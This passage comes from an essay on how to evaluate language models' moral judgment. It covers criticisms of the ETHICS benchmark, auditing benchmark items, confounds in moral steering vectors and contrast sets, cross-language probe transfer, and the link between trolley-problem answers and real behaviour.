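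Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, also relabelled 100 randomly chosen items from each of these three parts. In utilitarianism, they disagreed with the benchmark's label on 19 per cent of the pairs and thought 17 per cent needed more context. In deontology, 8 per cent needed more context, and a model could answer 18 per cent just by knowing what is physically impossible. They give no error rate for virtue ethics. They also do not report whether they saw the original labels first or how often they agreed with each other, so we can't tell how much of the 19 per cent comes from errors in the benchmark.

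### What a defender of ETHICS can reply

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure knowledge of widely shared judgments and of the factors that each theory emphasizes, and they never claimed to test whether a model is a utilitarian. Knowing what people find pleasant is necessary but not sufficient for applying most forms of utilitarianism. On this reading, a low score is good evidence that a model would apply the theory badly, but a high score shows only that the model meets one requirement for applying it well.

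A defender can also question the 19 per cent, because the workers ranked situations from the perspective of a typical person in the United States, and a philosophy degree gives no special insight into questions such as which of two bad first dates is worse. But we should expect these labels to be less secure than the others, because the rule for keeping these items was the loosest in the benchmark and allowed three of seven workers to dissent.

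The complaint about physical impossibility is only partly right. Most ethicists accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a model that excuses someone on this ground is applying a moral principle as well as physics. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models to connect facts about the world to values in this way. The complaint does hold when the excuse itself is absurd. If someone says they won't walk the dog because it has turned into a cloud, rejecting the excuse as nonsense requires no knowledge of duties.

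Whether an item seems to lack context depends largely on whether the rater accepts the instruction to assume ordinary circumstances. A rater who keeps thinking of exceptions, such as firefighters, will find many items unanswerable.

None of these replies justifies naming the scores after moral theories. ETHICS scores are reasonable evidence of how well a model predicts what English-speaking crowdworkers agree on, but poor evidence that one model is more utilitarian or deontological than another, because the theories disagree on hardly any of the items.

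### The same verdict for different reasons

A correct label does not show why a model chose it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, studied this with 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each part. They picked items that seemed to require moral judgment, because they found that general plausibility or surface wording was enough to answer many of the original items. This supports the critique by Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, although Machidon and colleagues do not say how many items they rejected. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item and gave reasons, as did seven language models.

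Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human label on 88 to 89 per cent of items. The annotators agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time.

The annotators and models also chose reasons from fixed lists. On some questions they could select several of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and promise-keeping. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of principles in both divided by the number in at least one. If one annotator picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3.

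| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Between the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, deontology (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason in justice items (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The overlap of 0.235 is low compared with the 88 per cent agreement on labels, but it is only slightly below the overlap between two people, which was 0.265. Most of the low overlap therefore reflects how many reasons are available for the same verdict. The models' agreement with each other is more striking because it suggests that they share a way of explaining moral judgments that people do not share.

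People and models also differed consistently in how they judged excuses. In one item, someone asked about paying cash at a toll booth says no, because he stole the car. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models labelled it morally wrong. Across the deontology items, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time.

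Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models react to the moral charge of the whole scene and fail to track how the excuse relates to the duty. That fits the toll booth example better than the one in which someone declines to walk a dog because he walked it yesterday. Several models label this morally wrong too, although it involves no theft or other obvious wrongdoing. Perhaps the models used "morally wrong" to mean that the excuse fails. Rewording the options would help to separate these explanations. The reasons the models generate when prompted may also not be what produced the labels.

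The three leading models and Google's two Gemma models also rejected the truck seller's claim to good publicity, which all the annotators found reasonable. The annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so people elsewhere might agree with these models.

### Changing one detail at a time

Small edits to an item can show what a model's verdict depends on without relying on the model's stated reasons. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a small model, BERT-base, classified advising "Lauren" to be sterilized "to improve the gene pool" as wrong with 55 per cent confidence. Changing the name to "Ruth" lowered the figure to 46 per cent, which reversed the verdict.

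In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more systematically, using minimal edits to 200 ETHICS items. They meant 100 of the edits to reverse the verdict, such as changing shampoo in someone's coffee to sugar, and the other 100 to leave it unchanged. Three of the researchers independently classified every edit, and all three agreed on 193. The seven disagreements were all about edits meant to reverse the verdict, such as replacing a crushed snail with a crushed mosquito.

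With a plain instruction and no examples, the four models they tested lost between 3.5 and 5.5 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on edited items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.0% | 91.5% |

The scores on edited items appear to combine both kinds of edit, which could hide a larger drop on edits that reverse the verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 94.5 per cent, or 11 errors in 200. If all 11 were on edits that reverse the verdict, its accuracy on those would be 89 per cent. A model that ignored the edits would get about half of the edited items right, far below GPT-4.1's overall score. So these models respond to the details of a case, and a defender of ETHICS can fairly cite this.

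The test is weaker as evidence of moral judgment, because a model can answer the coffee item just by knowing that people consume sugar and not shampoo. Thomas and colleagues also asked the models whether the behaviour was "socially acceptable", a question that covers bad manners as well as moral wrongs. Their results also depended on the prompting method, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary ETHICS items ranging from 72 to 93 per cent across ten methods. The lowest figure, however, comes from an elaborate method that they ran on fewer items.

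### Scoring the reasoning itself

MoReBench, the benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, scores reasoning instead of requiring a single correct verdict. For each of its 1,000 moral scenarios, experts listed points that good reasoning should include or avoid, for a total of more than 23,000 criteria. Another 150 examples cover ethical theories. In the case of the son who wants to mislead his mother about her care home, a criterion might be that the response considers how much she can still understand. Two responses could recommend opposite actions and both score well, so the benchmark can include the contested cases that ETHICS leaves out.

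A rubric of this kind measures whether the model mentions the right considerations, but a model could mention them without basing its recommendation on them. To check, an evaluator can change how much the mother understands and see whether the recommendation changes. Evaluators should also control for length, since a longer response is more likely to mention each point.

### How moral benchmarks compare with others

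Many benchmarks besides ETHICS have weak evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar. They classified 8.1 per cent, about 36, as alignment benchmarks and noted that these often target contested ideas such as harmlessness, but they did not count moral benchmarks separately.

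In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight whose rankings were unreliable, and checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Rankings on ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, than with each other.

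They found the same pattern in the answers to individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether a model would get an item right, first using one ability score per model for both benchmarks and then using a separate score for each. Separate scores improve the predictions if the benchmarks measure different things. On a measure of accuracy where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, the improvement was 0.012 both for pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark and for pairs of capability benchmarks. It was 0.032 for two benchmarks of the same safety concept.

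How much overlap with capability tests undermines a moral benchmark depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. ETHICS tests knowledge, and we would expect more capable models to know more about what people think is wrong. The overlap is a bigger problem for a benchmark that claims to measure how much a model cares about harm, because a capable model could be callous. The weaker correlations among ethics benchmarks are a problem for anyone who treats the benchmarks as interchangeable. However, Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which could account for much of the overlap with capability tests. They also point out that a concept like ethics may have several dimensions, in which case two good benchmarks could rank models differently.

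Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues grouped the formats into just two categories, scoring by a language model and everything else, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings. Method also mattered more than trait in Campbell and Fiske's data on schoolchildren. If two moral benchmarks agree and a language model scored both, the agreement may come from the scorer.

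### How to audit the items

An audit starts from a written statement of what a correct answer should show. For the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, the statement could be "the model knows which situation a typical American would find more pleasant" or "the model ranks acts by total well-being". The same item can pass under one statement and fail under the other. The auditor should also list the possible defects in advance, such as a wrong label, missing context, or an answer that requires no moral judgment. One item can have several defects, so the auditor should not add up the rates for different defects.

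The sample should be drawn at random from each part of the benchmark separately, because an overall average can hide one bad part. At least two people should then label each item without seeing the benchmark's label, the models' answers or each other's answers, and they should be able to mark an item as lacking necessary information. The raters should suit the construct, such as members of the relevant public for widely shared judgments and philosophers for what deontology requires.

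A sample of 100 gives only a rough error rate. The standard error of a rate p in a sample of n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 19 in 100, this is √(0.19 × 0.81/100) ≈ 0.039, and the 95 per cent interval is 11 to 27 per cent, or about 1.96 standard errors either way. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 13 to 28 per cent. To estimate the rate to within 4 points either way, an auditor would need about 1.96² × 0.19 × 0.81/0.04² ≈ 370 items. Small samples also make comparisons between parts of a benchmark unreliable. Missing context affected 17 per cent of the utilitarianism sample and 8 per cent of the deontology sample, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 18 points.

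These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. The auditors make mistakes too, and some of their disagreements with the benchmark will be their own errors. Suppose that every item has a correct yes-or-no answer, that the benchmark's label is wrong with probability k, and that an auditor is wrong with probability e, independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

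d = k(1 − e) + e(1 − k), which gives k = (d − e)/(1 − 2e).

Two auditors will disagree with each other at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so their disagreement rate gives an estimate of e. Annotators in Machidon and colleagues' study disagreed about 12 per cent of the time, which implies that e is about 0.064. If that figure applied to the utilitarianism pairs, 19 per cent disagreement would mean that about 0.126/0.872 ≈ 14 per cent of the labels were wrong. A model that got every pair right would then score only 86 per cent, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

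The auditor should also check how well a model could score without any moral judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues included a baseline that averages the vectors for the words in a text and ignores their order. On the utilitarianism pairs, where guessing gets 50 per cent, it scored 67.9 per cent and their best model scored 81.9. The baseline achieved (67.9 − 50)/(81.9 − 50) ≈ 56 per cent of the best model's improvement over guessing. That doesn't prove that the model relied on individual words. On a harder set, filtered to remove easy items, the model still scored 67.4 per cent while the baseline fell to 42.6. Other baselines to try are text length, sentiment, and a prompt that asks only whether the events are physically possible.

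Finally, the auditor can remove the defective items from the sample and rescore the models on the rest. If the models' ranking changes, researchers should not use the full benchmark to claim that one model is better than another until someone has corrected it.

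## Building contrasting texts and finding what else differs between them

Correct labels are enough for scoring a model, but a contrast set also needs two groups of texts that differ only in the concept. Such texts are hard to write even for simple concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the training data for a sentiment vector with the sentences "I am happy today because it is sunny" and "I am not happy today because it is raining". These sentences differ in sentiment, in the weather and in the word "not", and a vector computed from them would contain all three differences.

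### A worked example

Suppose activations have three coordinates, which respond to harm, unpleasantness and length. A researcher who wants a care vector compares two cruel acts with two broken conventions.

| Text | Harm | Unpleasantness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy trips a classmate | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A woman shuts a kitten in a freezer | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A man lifts weights in a suit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
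| A woman wears a sun hat indoors | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The cruel acts average (3, 4, 4) and the broken conventions (0, 0, 2), so the difference in means is v = (3, 4, 2). Its length is √29 ≈ 5.4, and its cosine similarity with the harm coordinate is 3/5.4 ≈ 0.56.

The researcher now pads the convention texts with harmless detail until their average on the length coordinate is also 4. The vector becomes (3, 4, 0). Its similarity with harm rises only to 3/5 = 0.6, because its unpleasantness coordinate (4) is still larger than its harm coordinate (3).

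To balance unpleasantness too, the researcher could replace the conventions with events that are as unpleasant as the cruel acts but hurt nobody, such as a smell of rotten eggs in an empty kitchen. The vector is then (3, 0, 0) on these three coordinates, which is pure harm. But the new events don't break any norms. If a fourth coordinate tracked norm-breaking and was 2 for both the cruel acts and the conventions, it would have cancelled before the replacement but not after, so the full vector would now be (3, 0, 0, 2). The researcher therefore has to measure all the features again after each change.

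Real vectors pick up unwanted features in the same way. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model write more formal reviews, using features learned from news articles and government proceedings. The steered model repeated the phrase "president of the Senate" because the features had captured the vocabulary of formal documents along with their style.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared steering vectors built from two equally large sets of texts for ten concepts. One set was balanced by topic, and in the other about 90 per cent of the texts came from one group of topics. Vectors made by subtracting an overall mean scored 0.565 on AxBench, a steering benchmark, with the balanced set and 0.306 with the skewed set. The cosine similarity between the skewed-set vectors and the topic direction reached 0.849. Removing their component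 along that direction raised the score to 0.583.

That repair works only if the researcher knows the unwanted direction accurately. Removing the unpleasantness coordinate from (3, 4, 0) leaves (3, 0, 0), as intended. But if the researcher estimates unpleasantness by comparing sad stories with cheerful ones, the sad stories will also contain harm, and the estimate might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). This is the same direction as (3, 4, 0), so removing it would leave nothing. When the unwanted feature usually accompanies the construct, building better texts is safer than subtracting the feature afterwards.

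### How psychologists built the Moral Foundations Vignettes

The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which appeared in 2015, were written for use in brain imaging, where sentence length alone can affect the results, so many of these features had to be controlled. The vignettes are sentences of 14 to 17 words that all begin with "You see". In one care vignette, a girl tells a boy that his older brother is much more attractive than he is. Most care vignettes involve strangers, to keep loyalty out of them, and the fairness vignettes avoid disobedience, which might bring in authority. With one exception, the vignettes contain none of the words that describe the foundations, so raters could not classify them by matching words.

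Then 616 people from an online panel rated the vignettes in three waves, with about 30 rating each one. They said how wrong the act was and chose the main reason from a list with one option for each foundation, including liberty, and one for "not morally wrong". A vignette stayed in the set only if at least 60 per cent chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20 per cent chose any one other foundation. In the final set of 132, average agreement with the intended category ranged from 69 per cent for care to 94 per cent for social norms.

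In a second study, 416 people rated the wrongness of all 132 vignettes. The ratings mostly grouped by foundation, but care split into emotional harm and physical harm, including harm to animals. A care vector made from these texts will therefore depend on the proportion of each kind of harm. Several fairness and sanctity vignettes also grouped with authority. The recommended subset contains the 90 vignettes that passed both studies.

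These controls make the foundations comparable with one another, but they leave large differences between any foundation and the social norms. On scales from 0 to 4, average wrongness ranged from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for sanctity, compared with 0.2 for social norms. The strength of people's emotional response ranged from 1.6 to 2.3, compared with 0.5 for social norms. These differences were deliberate, because the social-norm items were meant to be odd but innocent. Subtracting the social-norm items therefore leaves both wrongness and emotion in the vector.

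A sentiment score can miss this difference. The care and social-norm vignettes in Yu and colleagues' expanded set scored almost equally on the automatic measure they used. Such scores often depend on individual words, and a sentence can describe cruelty using only mild words. Human ratings would be a better way to match texts on unpleasantness.

### Impure or merely strange

All the sanctity vignettes involve physical disgust, and many describe unusual acts, such as using a stranger's toothbrush. Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued in 2015 that the purity scenarios psychologists commonly use are weirder and less severe than their harm scenarios. Differences between judgments of purity and harm might then come from weirdness or severity rather than a separate moral foundation. Schein and Gray later criticized building a theory on such atypical cases, which they compared to basing a model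 of mammals on the platypus.

The complaint about severity doesn't apply to the vignettes, because the raters found the sanctity violations the most wrong. The complaint about weirdness probably does apply. It matters for vectors whichever theory of morality is right, because a vector built by contrasting strange impure acts with ordinary cruelty will contain strangeness.

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto, who defend Moral Foundations Theory, replied to Gray and his colleagues on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They say that their critics attack a version of the theory in which each foundation is a sealed mechanism that responds to only one kind of violation. They make the weaker claim that people are prepared from birth to moralize several kinds of concern, so an impure act may also strike people as harmful. They concede that judgments of harm are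 more common than other moral judgments, at least in Western cultures. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help in building a contrast set, because a vector built from texts that evoke both harm and impurity will reflect both.

Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge harmful acts more harshly when they are larger or more frequent, while judgments of impure acts change much less. If the weirdness of impure acts caused this difference, judgments of weird harmful acts should also change less. *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* (Boots, 2025), a master's project, tested this with acts such as throwing a microwave at a cow. In a pilot study, people rated these acts about as weird as the purity violations and about as harmful as ordinary harm. Then 314 people rated the wrongness of ten acts of each kind from 1 to 100, with each act in either a small or a large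 version.

| Kind of act | Extra wrongness of the large version |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 11.1 points |
| Weird harm | 7.9 points |
| Purity | 0.7 points (not statistically significant) |

Weirdness reduced the effect of size by 3.2 points, so on these figures it explains about 31 per cent of the 10.4-point difference between ordinary harm and purity. The purity ratings also had room to rise, since the small versions of weird harm and purity started at almost the same level (72.7 and 73.4). Gray and Keeney's explanation from weirdness alone therefore looks too simple. Supporters of the harm account, including Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, can still argue that people see harm in impure acts, for example because incest may produce children with disabilities.

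Descriptions of weird harmful acts also make good comparison texts for purity violations. Subtracting them removes much of the strangeness and wrongness that a purity vector would otherwise contain.

### Virtue minus vice in two languages

Another way to build a contrast set is to compare good acts with bad ones. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this for the five foundations in English and Chinese, using Meta's Llama-3.1. They took words from an English dictionary of moral terms and a Chinese one, and had Gemini 3 Pro write a pair of sentences around each word. Both sentences start the same way, such as "When the homeless man asked for change", but one continues with a virtue and the other with a vice. Here, the narrator either shows compassion and gives money or shows indifference and gives only a look. The researchers asked Gemini for endings of equal length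 and similar structure.

The shared opening is a strength because subtracting one group from the other cancels out the setting. The subtraction leaves the difference between good and bad conduct, along with any difference in tone and wording. Gemini wrote all 15,222 samples, and nobody checked them on a large scale.

Hu and colleagues first trained a probe to sort the sentences into ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. Its accuracy peaked at 65.6 per cent for English, in layer 17, and at about 63 per cent for Chinese, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore carry information about the categories, but so do the dictionary words that Gemini had to include in the sentences. Testing a classifier that only counts words would show how much of the probe's accuracy could be explained by the words alone. The probe was most confident about virtuous sanctity,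 where the sentences mention temples and altars, and it often confused authority with loyalty.

Hu and colleagues then computed a vector for each foundation by subtracting the mean of the vice sentences from the mean of the virtue sentences. Adding the care vector raised the probe's probability for virtuous care by 0.113, and adding the sanctity vector raised its probability for virtuous sanctity by 0.313, so the vectors contain something specific to their foundations. The vectors also seem to share a large general component, because every one of them lowered the probe's score for sanctity vice. Hu and colleagues interpret this to mean that virtue always requires distance from degradation, but a shared contrast between pleasant and unpleasant language would have the same effect.

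Some of the steered texts support the simpler explanation. Given an opening about a visit to a historic temple, the unsteered model produced text expressing amazement at the architecture. Adding the sanctity vector produced praise for the "serene atmosphere" and the architecture, and subtracting it produced a complaint about a stench. Subtracting the fairness vector produced anger at a partner who had not done his share of a group project. Hu and colleagues count this as movement towards vice, although such anger looks more like concern for fairness than a lack of it.

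They also asked the model to describe the vectors by inserting activations into a prompt that requests the most relevant "moral keyword or ethical principle". The model described both the fairness and authority vectors as justice. It described the sanctity vector as doing good and avoiding harm, which is a description of care. Because the prompt asks for a moral term, a moral answer is weak evidence that a vector represents something moral, and the answers match only some of the vectors' names.

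### The effect on refusals

Hu and colleagues next used the vectors to change when the model refuses a request. Their method runs the ten-category probe on the request and, for each vice with a probability above 0.2, adds the vector for that foundation in proportion to the excess. With steering, 19.66 per cent of the attacks in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded. The steered model wrongly refused 2.00 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, many of which only sound dangerous. It answered a question about where to have a sick dog put down, which the original model had refused. Its output also warned against mixing bleach and vinegar, which the original model had promoted as a natural cleaner.

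These changes are useful, but they are weak evidence that the vectors work through five moral concerns. Adding a single foundation's vector all the time gave about the same improvement as adding the average of all five, so the improvement may come from what the vectors share. Adding vectors only when the probe detected a vice gave better results, and this switching may matter more than which vector is added. A researcher could test this by using the same switch with the average vector, and with a vector made from pleasant and unpleasant sentences that have no moral content. The threshold of 0.2 gave the lowest error on both benchmarks among the values tried, so a fair estimate needs new requests.

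### Why the probes transfer unevenly between languages

Hu and colleagues compared the languages by training a separate yes-or-no probe for each category in each language and testing it on the other language. Chinese probes recognized care in English text more accurately than English probes recognized it in Chinese text, by about 0.28. Chinese probes also did better on disloyalty, by about 0.29. English probes did better on virtuous sanctity (by 0.30) and virtuous authority (by 0.22).

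Hu and colleagues explain these gaps culturally. They suggest that the Chinese idea of care includes the Confucian virtue of *ren*, or benevolence, and is broader than the Western idea of avoiding harm. A probe trained on the broader idea would detect the narrower one, but not the reverse. This is possible, but they also say that the Chinese care words transfer well because the words are specific and intense, which is almost the opposite explanation. Their account is hard to test if either breadth or specificity can explain good transfer.

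The dictionaries are a more basic problem. The Chinese dictionary includes culturally distinctive terms by design, and it produced 11,014 samples, compared with 4,208 for English. A probe trained on more varied texts would probably transfer better even if the model represented care identically in both languages. The categories also differ. For example, the Chinese loyalty words include an idiom for an official who refuses bribes, which would fit more naturally under fairness in the English dictionary. Differences in which words each category contains could account for the English advantage for authority and sanctity, which the number of samples alone cannot explain.

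Sentence construction may also contribute. The probes read the activation at the last token, and the dictionary word may be closer to the end in one language than in the other. If the English sentences follow a few patterns such as "I showed compassion and", an English probe can rely on a pattern that is missing in Chinese.

Even the setting of a classifier's threshold can create a gap. Suppose that one direction separates care texts from other texts perfectly in both languages, with these scores:

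| | Care texts | Other texts | Threshold learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The Chinese threshold of 1.5 sorts every English text correctly, but the English threshold of 3 rejects every Chinese care text, so it sorts only half the Chinese texts correctly when the groups are equally large. This gap in accuracy is 0.5, larger than any that Hu and colleagues found, although the direction is the same and neither concept is broader. A researcher can rule out a gap caused by the threshold by reporting how often a random care text scores higher than a random other text, which does not depend on a threshold. In this example, the care text always scores higher, in both directions of transfer.

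To help separate the remaining explanations, a researcher could translate each set of sentences into the other language, take equal numbers from each category and repeat the test. If the sentences from the Chinese dictionary keep their advantage in English, the advantage comes from the choice of texts. If Chinese has the advantage whichever dictionary supplied the words, the model represents the two languages differently. That would still be a finding about Llama-3.1, and a claim about how Chinese speakers understand care would need data from Chinese speakers.

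### Choosing what to subtract

A researcher can contrast descriptions of cruelty with descriptions of kind acts or harmless but unpleasant events, as well as with neutral texts and descriptions of broken conventions or violations of other moral foundations.

| Texts subtracted from acts of cruelty | Mostly cancels | Stays in the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral events | General features of sentences | Harm, norm-breaking, wrongness, unpleasantness |
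| Kind acts in the same setting | Setting and subject matter | Harm versus help, bad versus good, tone |
| Broken conventions | Norm-breaking, some strangeness | Harm, most of the wrongness and emotion |
| Equally serious violations of another foundation | Norm-breaking, wrongness | Subject matter, any harm the two do not share |
| Equally unpleasant harmless events | Unpleasantness | Harm, norm-breaking, the intention to hurt |

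Neutral texts have a further drawback for comparing several foundations. If a researcher subtracts the same neutral mean n to get every foundation's vector, all the vectors contain −n and will look more alike. Suppose that the means for care and loyalty, a and b, are perpendicular to each other and to n, and all have length 1. Then (a − n)·(b − n) = 1 and both differences have length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2 rather than 0. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) avoids this by pairing each moral text with its own matched neutral text. The directions for six foundations still had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The paper did not include a matched set of emotional, non-moral texts, so it is unclear whether the foundations share something moral or only something emotional.

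Some researchers subtract the mean of the whole dataset when they have no matched texts, a practice that *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes as common. If care texts make up a share p of the dataset, with mean a, and all the other texts have mean r, the result is

a − (pa + (1 − p)r) = (1 − p)(a − r).

This vector has the same direction as care minus everything else. In a dataset with equal numbers of texts for five foundations and social norms, everything else is mainly other moral violations, so the vector is close to a contrast between care and the other foundations. Adding many neutral texts would change what the vector contains, even if the care texts stayed the same.

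The wording around a case can also differ between groups of texts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally". Its comparison texts include 221 pairs about prudence, etiquette, beauty and knowledge that also end in "is morally". A part of the model that responds only to the word "morally" will therefore respond equally to the moral pairs and these 221 pairs. Most of the purely descriptive pairs end in "is typically" or "are typically", so comparing the moral pairs with those would also pick up the difference in wording.

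The best comparison for concern for harm, as defined earlier, is the same case with less suffering. The man in one text leaves his elderly father, who cannot cook, alone until Monday. The contrasting text might say that the father loves to cook. The setting, the length and most of the words stay the same. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that comparing matched alternatives within one input reduces the influence of other content. The two texts still differ in unpleasantness, so the researcher needs a second contrast set, with sad but harmless events, to find out how much of the vector reflects unpleasantness.

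### Checks to run before naming a vector

A researcher should choose the pass criteria before computing the vector and use separate texts for building, tuning and testing it. The cut-offs below are reasonable starting points, but others are defensible.

| Check | Procedure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Matched length and sentiment | Compare the group averages for word count and for people's ratings of unpleasantness | Each difference is below 0.1 standard deviations |
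| Surface-only classifier | Train a classifier on length, punctuation and sentiment, and test it on 200 new texts, half from each group | Accuracy is below 57 per cent |
| Word-count classifier | Train a classifier on which words occur | The vector still separates the texts that this classifier gets wrong |
| Held-out paraphrases | Rewrite unseen texts without their moral vocabulary | The gap between the groups keeps at least 80 per cent of its size |
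| Changed templates | Build one vector from "You see" sentences and another from first-person sentences | The two are nearly as similar as vectors from two halves of one template |
| Non-moral texts of equal valence | Project unpleasant harmless events onto the vector | They lie at most a fifth of the way from the comparison group to the care group |

The limit of 57 per cent allows for chance, since the accuracy of guessing on 200 texts has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The expanded vignettes would fail this check because their care texts are longer. If lengths follow a normal distribution, a rule that uses only length would classify about 73 per cent of the texts correctly.

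It would be unreasonable to require a word-count classifier to perform at chance, because texts about cruelty will always contain different words from texts about sun hats. The classifier needs a different criterion, so the test concentrates on texts with misleading wording, such as a cruel act described in mild language.

The first vector in the worked example, (3, 4, 2), fails the check for equal valence. Its dot product is 33 with the average cruel act, 4 with the average broken convention, and 20 with the smell of rotten eggs, which has activation (0, 4, 2). The smell therefore lies (20 − 4)/(33 − 4) ≈ 55 per cent of the way from the average broken convention to the average cruel act, although it hurts nobody.

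Paraphrases test only whether the score stays the same when it should. The researcher also needs edits that should change the score. The ETHICS items edited by Thomas and colleagues are a good example to follow, since half of the edits reverse the verdict. Changing the father's name should leave the score almost unchanged, while giving him the ability to cook should lower it.

If the researcher builds the vector from a model's right and wrong answers, they need to check whether the right answers mostly use one label and the wrong answers another. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* examines a task in which the model had to answer "entailment" or "contradiction". On the contradiction items, right answers were almost always "contradiction" and wrong ones "entailment", so the difference between right and wrong was mostly a preference for one label.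 A different way of extracting the vector did not help, and accuracy on the entailment items fell to 44.2 per cent. The same would happen with moral cases if all the model's mistakes were calling wrong acts acceptable. Steering would then make it answer "wrong" more often, and the researcher would see the problem only by including acceptable acts.

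## Whether answers to short scenarios indicate moral judgment or conduct

Researchers who build a steering vector also need to measure its effect, and they usually use a set of short scenarios. Suppose a model answers that it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. A researcher might infer that the model would accept other sacrifices that save lives, that it would pull the lever if it controlled one, or that it answered out of concern for everyone's welfare. Each inference needs its own evidence, and psychologists have long argued about how much of it exists even for people.

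### From one scenario to others

Verdicts on trolley problems change with details that don't affect the number of deaths. Most people accept flipping a switch to save five lives at the cost of one, but almost everyone refuses to push a man off a footbridge for the same result, as FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) note in *What we say and what we do*.

In the best-known case against trolley problems, Christopher Bauman and colleagues argued in 2014 that the problems are more amusing than sobering, hardly resemble the moral situations people meet, and may not engage the same psychological processes as those situations. The last objection is the most serious because a test can predict behavior in situations it doesn't resemble if both depend on the same ability. An eye chart, for example, predicts who can read road signs.

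People's answers to a short scenario may depend on its setting. Earlier research on a standard trolley scenario had found that people's judgments depended on the role of the person who acts. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the same problem to a more familiar setting and found that the effect reversed.

Defenders of artificial cases reply that these let a researcher change one feature and hold the rest constant. According to Bostyn and Roets (2019), Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argue that trolley research is meant to explore processes within people, such as why the switch and footbridge cases feel different, and doesn't have to predict who will do what. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, points out that vaccination and hospital triage can pose the same kind of choice. These are good reasons to keep using such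 cases, but researchers still need to find an effect in other settings before they generalize it.

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) points out that in standard trolley problems, following the rule always means doing nothing, while getting the best outcome always means acting. A respondent who simply prefers to do nothing will therefore look like a strict follower of rules. Researchers can separate the two by adding cases where following the rule means acting and doing nothing gives the better outcome. For example, a doctor has promised to tell a patient the truth, but telling it would do more harm than staying silent.

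### From a verdict to an act

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets compared hypothetical answers with a choice that looked real in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Students rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said the five would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about the set-up and said what they would do.

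In the hypothetical version, 34 per cent said they would leave the shock with the five mice, but only 16 per cent of the students in the laboratory did so. Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted the hypothetical choice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no association), but their association with the real choice was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.35). Students who had favoured sacrifices in the dilemmas did report less doubt and discomfort about the real choice, and those of them who pressed the button pressed it sooner.

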